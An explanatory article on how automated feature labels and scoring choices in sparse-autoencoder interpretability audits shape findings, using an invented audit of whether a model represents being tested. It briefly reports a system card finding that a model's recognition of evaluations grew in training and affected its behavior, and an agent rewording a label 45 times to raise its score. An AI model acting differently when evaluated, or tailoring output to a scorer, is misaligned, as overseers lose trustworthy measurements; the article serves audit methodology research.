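# How automated feature labeling and feature selection change the results of interpretability audits

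## What an interpretability audit fixes and what it leaves to the analyst

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal workings, usually to resolve a safety question that the model's outputs do not answer. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use even when it writes nothing about the difference. Many audits use a long list of the model's internal features, each with a short description written by another language model. Two auditors can start from the same model and the same list and still report different findings, because getting from the list to a report takes a good deal of judgment.

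### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at each token is a list of numbers called the activation vector. In GPT-2, a small older model, the list has 768 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning, since it may be large on several unrelated kinds of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) therefore start from two hypotheses. The first is that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The second is that models fit in more concepts than this space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

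A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a public release of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models, write them as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output f(x) is much longer than x, and each of its entries is the value of one feature on that token. The decoder rebuilds an approximation of x, written x̂, by adding columns of W_dec, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Each column is one direction, and the set of features is the dictionary. If only features 17 and 902 are active on the token "exam", with values 4.1 and 2.3, the reconstruction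 is 4.1 times column 17, plus 2.3 times column 902, plus the decoder's offset.

SAE training rewards close reconstruction and penalizes using many features at once. SAE designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature values and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every value below a threshold that it learns separately for each feature. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An auditor who reads only the features will miss the remaining variance, which was up to 35%.

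### How a feature gets its label

A dictionary supplies directions and values for features but doesn't describe them in words. Nobody can read millions of features by hand, so language models write the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open pipeline that follows the usual process.

The team first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, and listed their activation strengths. An explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, used these passages to write a short description of the pattern, which serves as the feature's label. One feature was active on phrases such as "were forced to retreat" and "will return to", and its label described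 prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often a return or reversal. A model in a second role, the scorer, then receives the label and other passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. The autointerpretability score is the scorer's success rate or a similar measure; the exact task and formula vary between scoring methods. The team estimates that labeling a million features this way costs about $200.

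A label is one model's summary of a few dozen passages. It describes the text on which a feature is active, which may not be the most useful thing to know about the feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that had no simple description in terms of the input, but when it was active, it made the model produce words about reputation.

### Why auditors want to share a dictionary

The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights affects which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a partner in another. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they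 are at right angles). On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, 30% were shared. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and when they compared nine SAEs for that model, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Some of the features without a close match had good labels. One SAE contained a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, whose label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned match in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and concerned characters inside longer words. The second SAE probably had no feature for these abbreviations, so an auditor using it alone would not have found one.

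In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with more runs. They compared 96 GPT-2 SAEs that had 16,384 features each and differed only in their starting weights. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Just over half of the features (52.2%) reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 30% from Llama because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew.

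Unstable features, those that fail to reappear, also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far less than removing stable features did. The labels of unstable features are also more often about spelling, with the word "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features. This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor looking for an abstract concept, but unstable features are also rarer in text than stable ones, and a feature for something like being tested could well be rare. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, with about 8% of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

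Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more hopeful. They reached an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features of separately trained TopK SAEs, though this does not mean that 80% of features recur. They argue that the field should make such consistency a standard requirement because, if every training run yields different features, other teams cannot reproduce a finding about feature 902, and somebody has to label each new dictionary from scratch.

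Auditors can easily avoid this problem by all downloading the same dictionary, for example from a release like Gemma Scope 2. Two auditors who use the same file will compute the same value for every feature on every token of any text they share. But they still have to choose the file. At selected layers, McDougall and colleagues offer up to four dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, at three sites within the layer. Google's model card for one of the Gemma models, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which studies released SAEs and labels because practitioners rely on them, used 16,384 features and the sparsest setting. Its main result held when the size and sparsity changed, but this could only be known by testing it.

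### From the dictionary to a finding

Suppose that an auditor has to answer the question "does this model represent being tested?" Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has investigated something close to it. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company describes an inspection of the model's internal representations and concludes that its recognition of evaluation scenarios grew more salient during training and influenced some of its behavior. It also recommends that such audits become a standard part of safety testing before release. The case that follows is invented and much simpler. The auditor has the model and one dictionary, and before she can write a finding she has to decide, in roughly this order:

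1. Which text to run through the model. Ordinary web pages contain few passages that resemble a safety test, and a benchmark collection contains little else.
2. Which passages stand for each feature: how many, how long, and whether they come from the strongest activations or from the whole range. Chance then decides which passages end up in a particular draw.
3. Which explainer writes the labels and with what prompt, or whether to accept labels that somebody has already published.
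4. Which scorer and scoring method to use, and how low a score disqualifies a label.
5. How to find candidates among tens of thousands of features. She could search the labels for words like "test" and "evaluation", or look for features whose values differ between test prompts and ordinary prompts.
6. How many candidates to inspect before she stops.
7. What activation threshold to set, and how many active tokens it takes before a whole text counts.
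8. Which ordinary prompts to use for comparison. If they differ from the test prompts in length or format as well as in purpose, a feature for length or format will look like a feature for testing.
9. How to word the result.

The choice of corpus can determine whether a feature has any examples. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never activated in 10 million tokens of one web corpus, compared with 1% on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

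Two auditors given the same dictionary can report different findings. Suppose it contains a feature that is strongly active on school exams and more weakly active on prompts in which a user seems to be checking the model's honesty. The first auditor samples only the strongest activations, gets the label "exam questions and answer sheets", searches her labels for "evaluation", and reports that she found nothing relevant. The second samples the whole range, gets the label "situations in which someone is under assessment", and reports that the model represents being tested. A reviewer would struggle to find a mistake in either procedure, but the second auditor's report claims more than he has shown, because a feature for text about assessment is different from a representation of the model's own situation. Templeton and colleagues gave a similar warning about features for deception, since knowing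 about lies differs from being capable of lying and from actually lying.

The two auditors disagree about the label and the conclusion, and they may also disagree about the score. These three outputs can change independently. A fresh set of scoring passages can change the score without changing the label. Raising the activation threshold may change an auditor's conclusion without changing the label or the score, and two differently worded labels may support the same finding. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) kept the SAE fixed and varied the corpus, the draw, the explainer and the phrasing of the label. The labels remained close in meaning by standard measures of text similarity, but the scores varied substantially. Rereading the labels is therefore a poor way to check that an analysis is stable. The study covers labels, scores and feature rankings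 but not audit conclusions, so it doesn't show whether an unstable score leads to a different finding.

### Agreement and truth

A result is reliable if repeating the analysis would give the same result, and valid if it is true. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the reliability of scores but left open whether the scores capture interpretability. They treat reliability as a precondition for claiming validity, which seems right, because if a score changes with the draw, a single reading is weak evidence about the feature.

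However, agreement does not prove truth. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and labels for the SAEs' features could still reach high scores. The share of features that were stable across seeds collapsed, which distinguished the random network from a trained one. An auditor who looked only at labels and scores might have reported meaningful features in a model that had none.

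A shared dictionary has the same limitation. It leads two auditors to agree about features that another seed might not have produced, so their agreement partly reflects a single training run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features an SAE finds are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A cautious auditor could repeat the search in a second dictionary trained with a different seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries trained with extra seeds, but only at selected layers and for one combination of size and sparsity.

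There are more direct tests of whether a label is true. Templeton and colleagues checked whether the concept was reliably present when a feature was active, and whether changing the feature's value changed the model's behavior in a matching way. They had more trouble checking whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. This matters a great deal for the invented audit, because without that check, a feature that stays inactive during a test is weak evidence that the model has failed to recognize the test.

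### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists call the freedom that such choices leave "researcher degrees of freedom." *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term for decisions that researchers make while collecting and analyzing data, such as when to stop collecting, which observations to exclude, and which measures to compare. Each option may be defensible, but it becomes a problem when a researcher tries several and reports the one that worked.

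"False-Positive Psychology" shows how flexible analysis can produce false positives. It describes a real experiment on 20 students, whose data appeared to show that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger. The statistics were legitimate (p = .040), but the original write-up left out a third song, several other measures, and that the team had checked the results after about every ten participants. The analysis also adjusted for the age of each participant's father, and without that adjustment the effect was no longer significant (p = .33). In simulated data with no real effect, a researcher who combined four common kinds of flexibility got at least one significant result 60.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected at the usual threshold.

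Simmons and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about the right decision and the desire for a particular result, and they say explicitly that malice is not the cause. Both conditions can hold in an audit, where the analyst may want a striking discovery or a clean report before a product launch. The 60.7% figure does not carry over to audits, because many audit findings involve no significance test and so have no nominal error rate for comparison, and because a dictionary offers far more candidates to search than a psychology experiment has measures.

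A specification is one complete set of choices, from the examples to the final claim. If each of the nine decisions in the invented audit had two defensible options, there would be 512 specifications for a single model, dictionary and question. Most of them might well lead to the same answer, but an auditor who has run only one cannot tell whether they do.

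## How examples, explainer models and prompts change a feature's label

Auditors read only the label for most features in a dictionary. The label's wording depends on the example passages, the prompt and the explainer model used to write it, and researchers have varied most of these settings one at a time. Changing a setting usually moves the average score of a large set of labels by only a few hundredths, but it can give a single feature a quite different label, and an audit finding may depend on a single feature.

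### Which passages the explainer receives

A common feature may be active on thousands of passages, but the explainer receives only a few dozen. Top-activating sampling takes the passages with the highest feature values. Random sampling draws at random from all passages on which the feature is active. Quantile sampling ranks these passages by value, divides the ranking into equal parts and takes the same number from each. The strongest passages often look the cleanest but are not typical. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied labels for Gemma 2 features in the SPAR research program in fall 2025, report that weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total and looked much noisier.

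Paulo and colleagues compared the three rules on a test set of more than 500 features. They graded the labels mainly by detection, in which the scorer picks out the passages that activate the feature, and by fuzzing, in which it judges whether the right tokens are marked. When their explainer received the top-activating passages for one feature, it wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When it received passages from the whole activation range, its label covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*. The feature apparently responds to the letters "buff" as well as to the idea of a buffer, and only the passages that activated it less strongly showed this. The wider label also scored higher on detection, 0.93 against 0.74.

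For another feature, the wider sample produced a worse label. The explainer's label based on the top-activating passages was about food, leftovers and eating, and it scored 0.89. When the explainer was given passages from the whole activation range, it wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity". This label could fit almost any sentence, and it scored 0.54, close to chance. Paulo and colleagues also warn that quantile sampling can lead to labels too broad to mean anything.

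These two features are extreme cases. Over the whole test set, the median detection score was 0.72 with top-activating passages and 0.74 with either of the other rules, while randomly assigned labels scored 0.51. The 0.02 gap is partly due to how the team tested the labels. It drew its scoring passages evenly from ten bands of activation strength, so labels written from passages across the whole range were tested on the same kind of text used to write them.

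An invented feature shows why the choice can still matter to an audit. Suppose that a feature is active on these six passages:

| Passage | Feature value |
|---|---|
| He went all-in with nothing and everyone folded | 9.6 |
| Her bluff on the last card finally got called | 9.2 |
| A big bet to represent the flush he never had | 8.9 |
| The feint drew the defenders away from the bridge | 5.1 |
| He told the buyer that the roof had never leaked | 3.8 |
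| She hid the letter before her brother came in | 2.4 |

One auditor gives the explainer the top three passages and gets the label "bluffing in poker". A second auditor divides the list into three pairs, takes one passage from each (the bluff, the feint and the roof), and gets "deception of another person to gain an advantage". Both labels fit their passages. Each auditor then searches the labels for "decei", "decept", "mislead" and "lying", and only the second auditor finds and inspects the feature. Searching for "bluff" as well would have found it for the first auditor, who would have had to think of poker beforehand.

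If the feature's high values occur almost only in passages about poker, "bluffing in poker" is the better guide to what a high value means, so the second label isn't always better. The outcome would also be reversed for the food feature, because a search for "food" finds only the label from the top-activating passages.

### How the prompt presents the passages

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested many of the same settings with other measures, using 1,000 random features from one layer of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary. One measure, clarity, is high if text that a language model writes from the label activates the feature more strongly than ordinary text does. Another, purity, is high if the feature's strong activations are confined to text that fits the label. The table shows their clarity results beside the fuzzing scores of Paulo and colleagues. The two columns use different scales,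 so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Setting | Paulo and colleagues: median fuzzing score | Puri and colleagues: mean clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Source of passages | top 0.73, random 0.76, quantiles 0.77 | not compared |
| Number of passages | 10: 0.73, 20: 0.74, 40: 0.76, 60: 0.75 | 5: 0.56, 15: 0.57, 50: 0.60 |
| How the prompt shows activation | marks only 0.75, marks and strengths 0.76 | brackets 0.57, numbers 0.59 |
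| Worked examples in the prompt | not compared | none 0.53, two 0.57, twenty 0.61 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | without 0.76, with 0.76 | not compared |
| Explainer | Llama 8B 0.70, Llama 70B 0.76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.75 | Llama 1B 0.39, Llama 8B 0.50, Llama 70B 0.54, GPT-4o 0.61 |

Giving the explainer model more example passages helps a little, but Paulo and colleagues found no further gain beyond about 40. Making the passages slightly longer or shorter made no significant difference to their scores. However, they expect 32-token passages to work badly for features that depend on a longer context, and Puri and colleagues used single sentences. This seriously limits audits, because the signs that a conversation is a test, or that one speaker is deceiving another, may be spread over several pages.

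Both teams gave the explainer only passages on which the feature was active, so it had to guess where the pattern stopped. EleutherAI, which developed the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, explained in a July 2024 post that the resulting labels can be too broad or too narrow. If a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad, and "the word stop after don't" is too narrow. For a feature that seemed to concern video, Parkhamchuk and Payne had a language model write sentences about music videos. These did not activate the feature, which turned out to concern recorded evidence. Neither Paulo and colleagues nor Puri and colleagues tested whether adding inactive examples like these to the standard prompt improves labels in general.

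Prompts mark the active tokens in several ways. Paulo and colleagues put them between double angle brackets and list their strengths after the passage. Puri and colleagues average the values over each word, rescale them from 0 to 10, and use one kind of bracket for weak activations and another for strong ones. A variant that drops the brackets and lists the most active words with their numbers did slightly better, which contradicts an earlier study. All of these formats need a cut-off for what counts as active, and the choice of cut-off has its own effects.

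The wording of the instructions differs more than the formats do. Puri and colleagues tell the explainer to focus on the marked tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary. Paulo and colleagues ask more generally for patterns in the text. The narrower instruction probably encourages labels that leave out needed context. Puri and colleagues describe a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt", although they don't attribute this error to a prompt. Sentences written from that label would be about clothing and would seldom activate the feature.

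Their prompt also lets the explainer answer that it found no concept, which the prompt of Paulo and colleagues does not. Many features may have no clear pattern. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from a dictionary of 262,000 for Gemma 3 27B and found no sufficiently coherent pattern in the top-activating passages for 155 of them. If a prompt requires a label anyway, the explainer will write a plausible one, and the auditor's search will treat it like any other label.

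Prompts usually also ask for short labels so that auditors can scan them. In one case from Parkhamchuk and Payne, the standard pipeline wrote 89 words listing days of the week and time ranges, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" covered the pattern. A long list produces more matches in a keyword search, including more false ones.

Adding worked examples to the prompt steadily improved clarity but raised the price from $2.13 to $5.09 per thousand features. The examples also show the explainer how abstract a label should be. Puri and colleagues include one example whose label is the presence of the word "all" and another whose label concerns US deterrence policy, so their prompt covers both concrete and abstract labels. EleutherAI found that asking for step-by-step reasoning led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vague labels, and Paulo and colleagues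 later measured no significant gain from it.

Small differences in several settings can add up. Neuronpedia, a public website where many auditors look up features, hosts labels for the same Gemma 2 dictionary that Puri and colleagues used. Both sets of labels come from top-activating passages, and the team describes the differences in prompt and data preparation as minor. Yet the Neuronpedia labels had a mean clarity of 0.43, compared with 0.57 for the team's own, a larger gap than any single setting produced in the team's tests, except the explainer model. The comparison is biased toward the team's labels because the team had refined its prompt using the same measures.

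### Which model writes the label

Very small explainer models do badly. The smallest one that Puri and colleagues tested, with 1 billion parameters, often failed to follow the answer format. The gains from using a larger explainer shrink above about 70 billion parameters. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeler had almost the same median scores.

Equal scores do not imply equal wording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* compares labels for the same Gemma 3 features from two explainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Neuronpedia's default. Many pairs are identical or nearly so. Others differ in scope:

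| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|
| mice | animals in studies |
| airport | airport security |
| damage | damage, accidents, and injuries |
| historical events | negative historical events |

An auditor who searches for "security" or "accidents" would find two of these features with Gemini's labels and neither with Claude's. A keyword search matches specific words, so the similarity in meaning that van der Ben and colleagues measured would not help the auditor find them.

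The explainer can also change which features count as relevant. The study's author had a language model sort the labels by whether they described content or something else, such as spelling or formatting. At layer 53, 55% of Claude's labels described content, compared with 70% of Gemini's, for almost the same set of features. An auditor who starts by discarding features without content labels would keep more features with Gemini's labels.

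### Other routes to a label

To capture what a feature does, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, label features from their effects on the model's output instead of from passages. Their cheaper method, VocabProj, needs a single matrix multiplication:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v_f)

Here v_f is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's last internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result w shows which tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The explainer receives the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed tokens and describes what they have in common. A second method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed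 most.

A feature's label can change greatly depending on whether it is based on the passages that activate the feature or the words the feature promotes. One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition but promoted words about war, which suggests a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A label based on the passages alone would not mention war, and one based on the output alone would suggest a feature about armed conflict.

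The team compared the methods by testing each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not. For the output test, the team amplified the feature while the model wrote text, and a judge used the label to try to pick out that text from two other sets written with different features amplified. Labels from passages did better on the input test and labels from outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined all the evidence usually did best on both. Labels from outputs also helped the team find text that activated some features previously thought to be dead, which is useful when an auditor's corpus contains no examples of a feature.

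Parkhamchuk and Payne tried to improve labels through active testing. They first judged the labels that Delphi, the software library for Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, generated for 50 features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, and found 19 (38%) faulty. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the feature's inputs when its effect on the output was the better explanation, two were wrong, and three were unclear or too wordy. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that was active on tokens ending in "u".

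They then built an agent, a language model that could sample passages that activate a feature at any strength, look up the tokens the feature promotes, amplify the feature, and write new sentences to test a hypothesis. On 27 features, the agent's labels scored 81.6% on average, and the standard pipeline's scored 83.8%. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times the price that Paulo and colleagues give for the standard pipeline.

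The agent's labels could still be better than the pipeline's, despite the equal scores. Labels by human experts, who had the same kinds of tools, averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, an expert wrote that it was active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% for detection, while the pipeline's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, apparently because the simple rule was easier for the scorer to apply. The agent also learned to tailor its labels to the scorer. On one feature, it reworded its label 45 times to try to gain 2%, without investigating further. Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence that many features have no clean one-sentence description, but scoring that favors simple labels could also explain much of the result.

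The researchers got the 38% figure by judging the first 50 features in one dictionary against their own five criteria. Meng and colleagues got a much less favorable result, finding that only 23 of their 200 features (11.5%) had both a coherent pattern and an accurate Neuronpedia label. Their dictionary was 16 times larger and belonged to a different model, so neither number is a general error rate for labels.

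Meng and colleagues proposed a way to label features that needs no passages after training. They add a feature's direction to a language model's internal state while it processes a fixed prompt, and the model completes the sentence "The target concept is:". They trained Gemma 3 27B to do this with 48,000 features that already had good labels. They then tested it on new features that had passed a strict quality filter, and a judge found that its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 56.1% of them. The judge counted two labels as agreeing even if one was broader or narrower than the other, or if they were only strongly associated.

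In some of the disagreements, the new method gives the better label. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", the word on which the feature is consistently most active. The method uses only the feature's direction, so two auditors with the same trained model and settings would get the same label without having to agree on a sample of passages. But the labels in its training data came from top-activating passages, so its own labels may be too narrow in the same way.

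### One label for many features

Another drawback of short labels is that many features can share one. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 distinct labels in a public collection of 722 labeled features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. About 82% of the features share their label with at least one other, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns".

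McCann also measures how far a label narrows down the choice of feature. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits of information to identify the right one. The average over all N features is

H(F | A) = Σ (n_a / N) log₂ n_a

where the sum runs over the distinct labels and n_a is the number of features with label a. For this collection the result is 2.85 bits, out of the 9.50 needed to pick one feature from 722 with no label. That is about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features.

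People, not language models, wrote these labels. McCann uses them as a stand-in for automated labels and expects automated ones to collide more often, but did not measure this. The collection is also unusual in that its most common labels are largely about singular and plural forms, so a more varied set of features might collide less. Many of the "plural nouns" features come from different layers or parts of the two models, and an auditor with one dictionary would see only the features from one place. But labels also collide within one place. For example, ten features labeled "she" all come from the same place.

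The human annotators sometimes added notes with details missing from the short labels. Some "plural nouns" features were active in algebra or scientific text, and others predicted words like "are" and "were". If an auditor reports that a model uses "the plural nouns feature", a colleague can't tell which one she means unless she gives its number.

### The same meaning in another script

A label such as "deception" doesn't mention a language, so a reader will assume that the feature responds to deception in any language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tests this assumption with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one alphabet into the other letter by letter, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script.

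The author took 300 sentences and looked for features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both the English original and a reworded Russian version of each. After discarding features whose labels did not describe content, the author checked whether the rest were also active on other versions of the same sentence. The table gives the share of cases in which the remaining features were inactive.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
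|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Original Russian translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The English and Russian rates are low partly because the author selected features that were active in those languages. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, where the gap grows with depth. Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four forms in training data, which would fit the pattern. The test checks only the last token of each sentence, so it can count a feature as missed even if it was active earlier in the sentence.

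Gemini's labels gave almost the same ratio between the scripts as Claude's (1.36 and 1.35 at layer 53), so using Gemini instead would not have removed the problem. The author also checked 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the passages that activated the feature most. But only 58% of the missed sentences contained the labeled concept, even in part. In the rest, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions for a reason its label did not cover. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" was active on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

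The miss rates therefore reflect both features that respond less reliably in Serbian and labels that were incomplete from the start. The author suggests giving explainer models passages in several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent text, but has not tested either remedy.

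## How scoring methods give the same label different scores

Auditors often use a label's score to decide whether to trust it. The score depends on the label, but also on the scorer's task, the model used as the scorer, and the passages in the test. Changing only the passages can lower a nearly perfect score to close to chance.

### Four common scores

Suppose a feature is active only on the word "shall" in contracts, but its label is "legal text". The label is too broad, because most legal text does not activate the feature. To test the label, a scorer needs passages that activate the feature (positives) and passages that don't (negatives). The four most common methods give the scorer different tasks.

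| Method | What the scorer receives | What the scorer does | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Label and passages | Predicts the feature's value on every token | Pearson correlation of predicted and true values |
| Detection | Label and unmarked passages | Decides whether each passage activates the feature | Balanced accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | Label and passages with some tokens marked | Decides whether the marked tokens fit the label | Balanced accuracy or AUC |
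| Purity | Label and passages | Grades each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how well it fits the label | Average precision |

Simulation is the oldest of the four. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it for language models in 2023. They had GPT-4 label individual neurons of GPT-2 XL and then predict the neurons' activity from the labels alone. If a_t is the true value on token t, â_t is the predicted value, and ā and m are their averages, the score is

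r = Σ (a_t − ā)(â_t − m) / √[Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (â_t − m)²]

where the sums run over every token in every test passage. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions are unrelated to the truth. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the scorer only has to get the relative strengths right.

On the five words "The tenant shall pay rent", the invented feature has the values 0, 0, 8, 0, 0. With the accurate label "the word 'shall' in contracts", a scorer might predict 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which gives r = 1. With "legal text", it might predict 0, 6, 6, 0, 6, and r falls to 0.41. Simulation therefore gives a lower score to a label that leads the scorer to predict activation on the wrong words. But simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers tend to test labels on a small set of passages that mixes the strongest activations with random text. Such a set contains little evidence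 about weaker activations or near misses.

Detection asks only about whole passages. Its balanced accuracy is

BA = ½ (share of positives accepted + share of negatives rejected)

and guessing gives 0.5. Some teams use the AUC instead, which requires graded answers, such as the scorer's probability of "yes". It is the chance that a random positive gets a higher rating than a random negative, so guessing again gives 0.5. In the prompt that Paulo and colleagues use, the scorer receives five shuffled passages at a time and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. Detection cannot reveal whether a label identifies the right word. On the sentence about the tenant, "legal text" would get full credit.

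Fuzzing uses the same formulas but tests whether a label fits the marked tokens. The feature is active on the marked tokens in positive examples and inactive on them in negative examples. A label that names the right kind of word but the wrong context can still score well, because the marks show the scorer which words to consider.

Purity, which comes from Puri and colleagues, runs in the opposite direction. It ranks the passages by the feature's value and checks whether those that fit the label come first. If M passages fit, then

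AP = (1/M) Σ (precision at the rank of each fitting passage)

where precision at a rank is the share of passages down to that rank that fit. If the first, second and fourth of five passages fit, the average precision is (1 + 1 + ¾)/3, or 0.92. For the "shall" feature, the highest-ranked passages are all contracts. The label "legal text" would therefore get a perfect score if the sample happened to contain no other legal text. The middle grade adds another choice, because this formula needs a yes or no for each passage.

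Paulo and colleagues also proposed three less common scores. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the passages into vectors, and checks whether the positives lie closer to the label than the negatives do. Surprisal scoring checks whether the label helps a language model predict the text. For a passage x, it computes

log p(x | label) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

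and then the AUC of this difference across positives and negatives. Intervention scoring concerns the feature's effects. The team amplifies the feature while the model writes, and measures how much more probable the label becomes to a scorer that has read the altered text instead of ordinary output. Comparisons are fair only at a fixed strength of amplification, since a strong enough push makes a model repeat a few words, which are easy to describe.

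### When two methods disagree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 labels with several methods and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Fuzzing agreed fairly well with simulation (0.75) and detection (0.73). Detection and simulation agreed much less with each other (0.44), which makes sense because detection tests passages and simulation tests tokens.

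The scores for an individual label can differ much more. One label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer could confirm that a marked "is" was a linking verb, but such verbs occur in so much text that it could not tell which passages would activate the feature. An auditor who keeps labels above 0.7 would keep this one if they used fuzzing and discard it if they used detection. Another label, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Simulation is much harder here because it requires predicting which pieces of the address activate the feature, not just recognizing a marked address.

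Fuzzing scores match human judgments slightly better than simulation or detection scores do. People rated how well 81 labels described particular passages, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding scores. However, judging whether a label fits a given passage is close to the fuzzing task itself, so the ratings may be too high for overly broad labels, as fuzzing scores are.

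Lower cost probably explains much of the popularity of detection and fuzzing. The team estimates that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B costs $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing, and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adds that simulation needs a fairly capable scorer, and proposes a method that uses no labels.

### Which model does the scoring

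Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers. The table shows the median scores.

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

A small scorer model gives every set of labels lower scores. Increasing the scorer's size beyond 70 billion parameters doesn't improve fuzzing or detection scores, but it still improves scores on simulation, the hardest task. Simulation scores from papers that use different scorers are therefore not comparable, even if everything else matches.

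Even when two scorers give similar median scores, a cut-off can also discard different shares of the labels. A quarter of the labels had detection scores below 0.63 with Llama 70B as the scorer, and a quarter were below 0.58 with Claude. An auditor who discards every label below 0.60 would therefore lose more than a quarter of the labels with Claude, but less than a quarter of the same labels with Llama.

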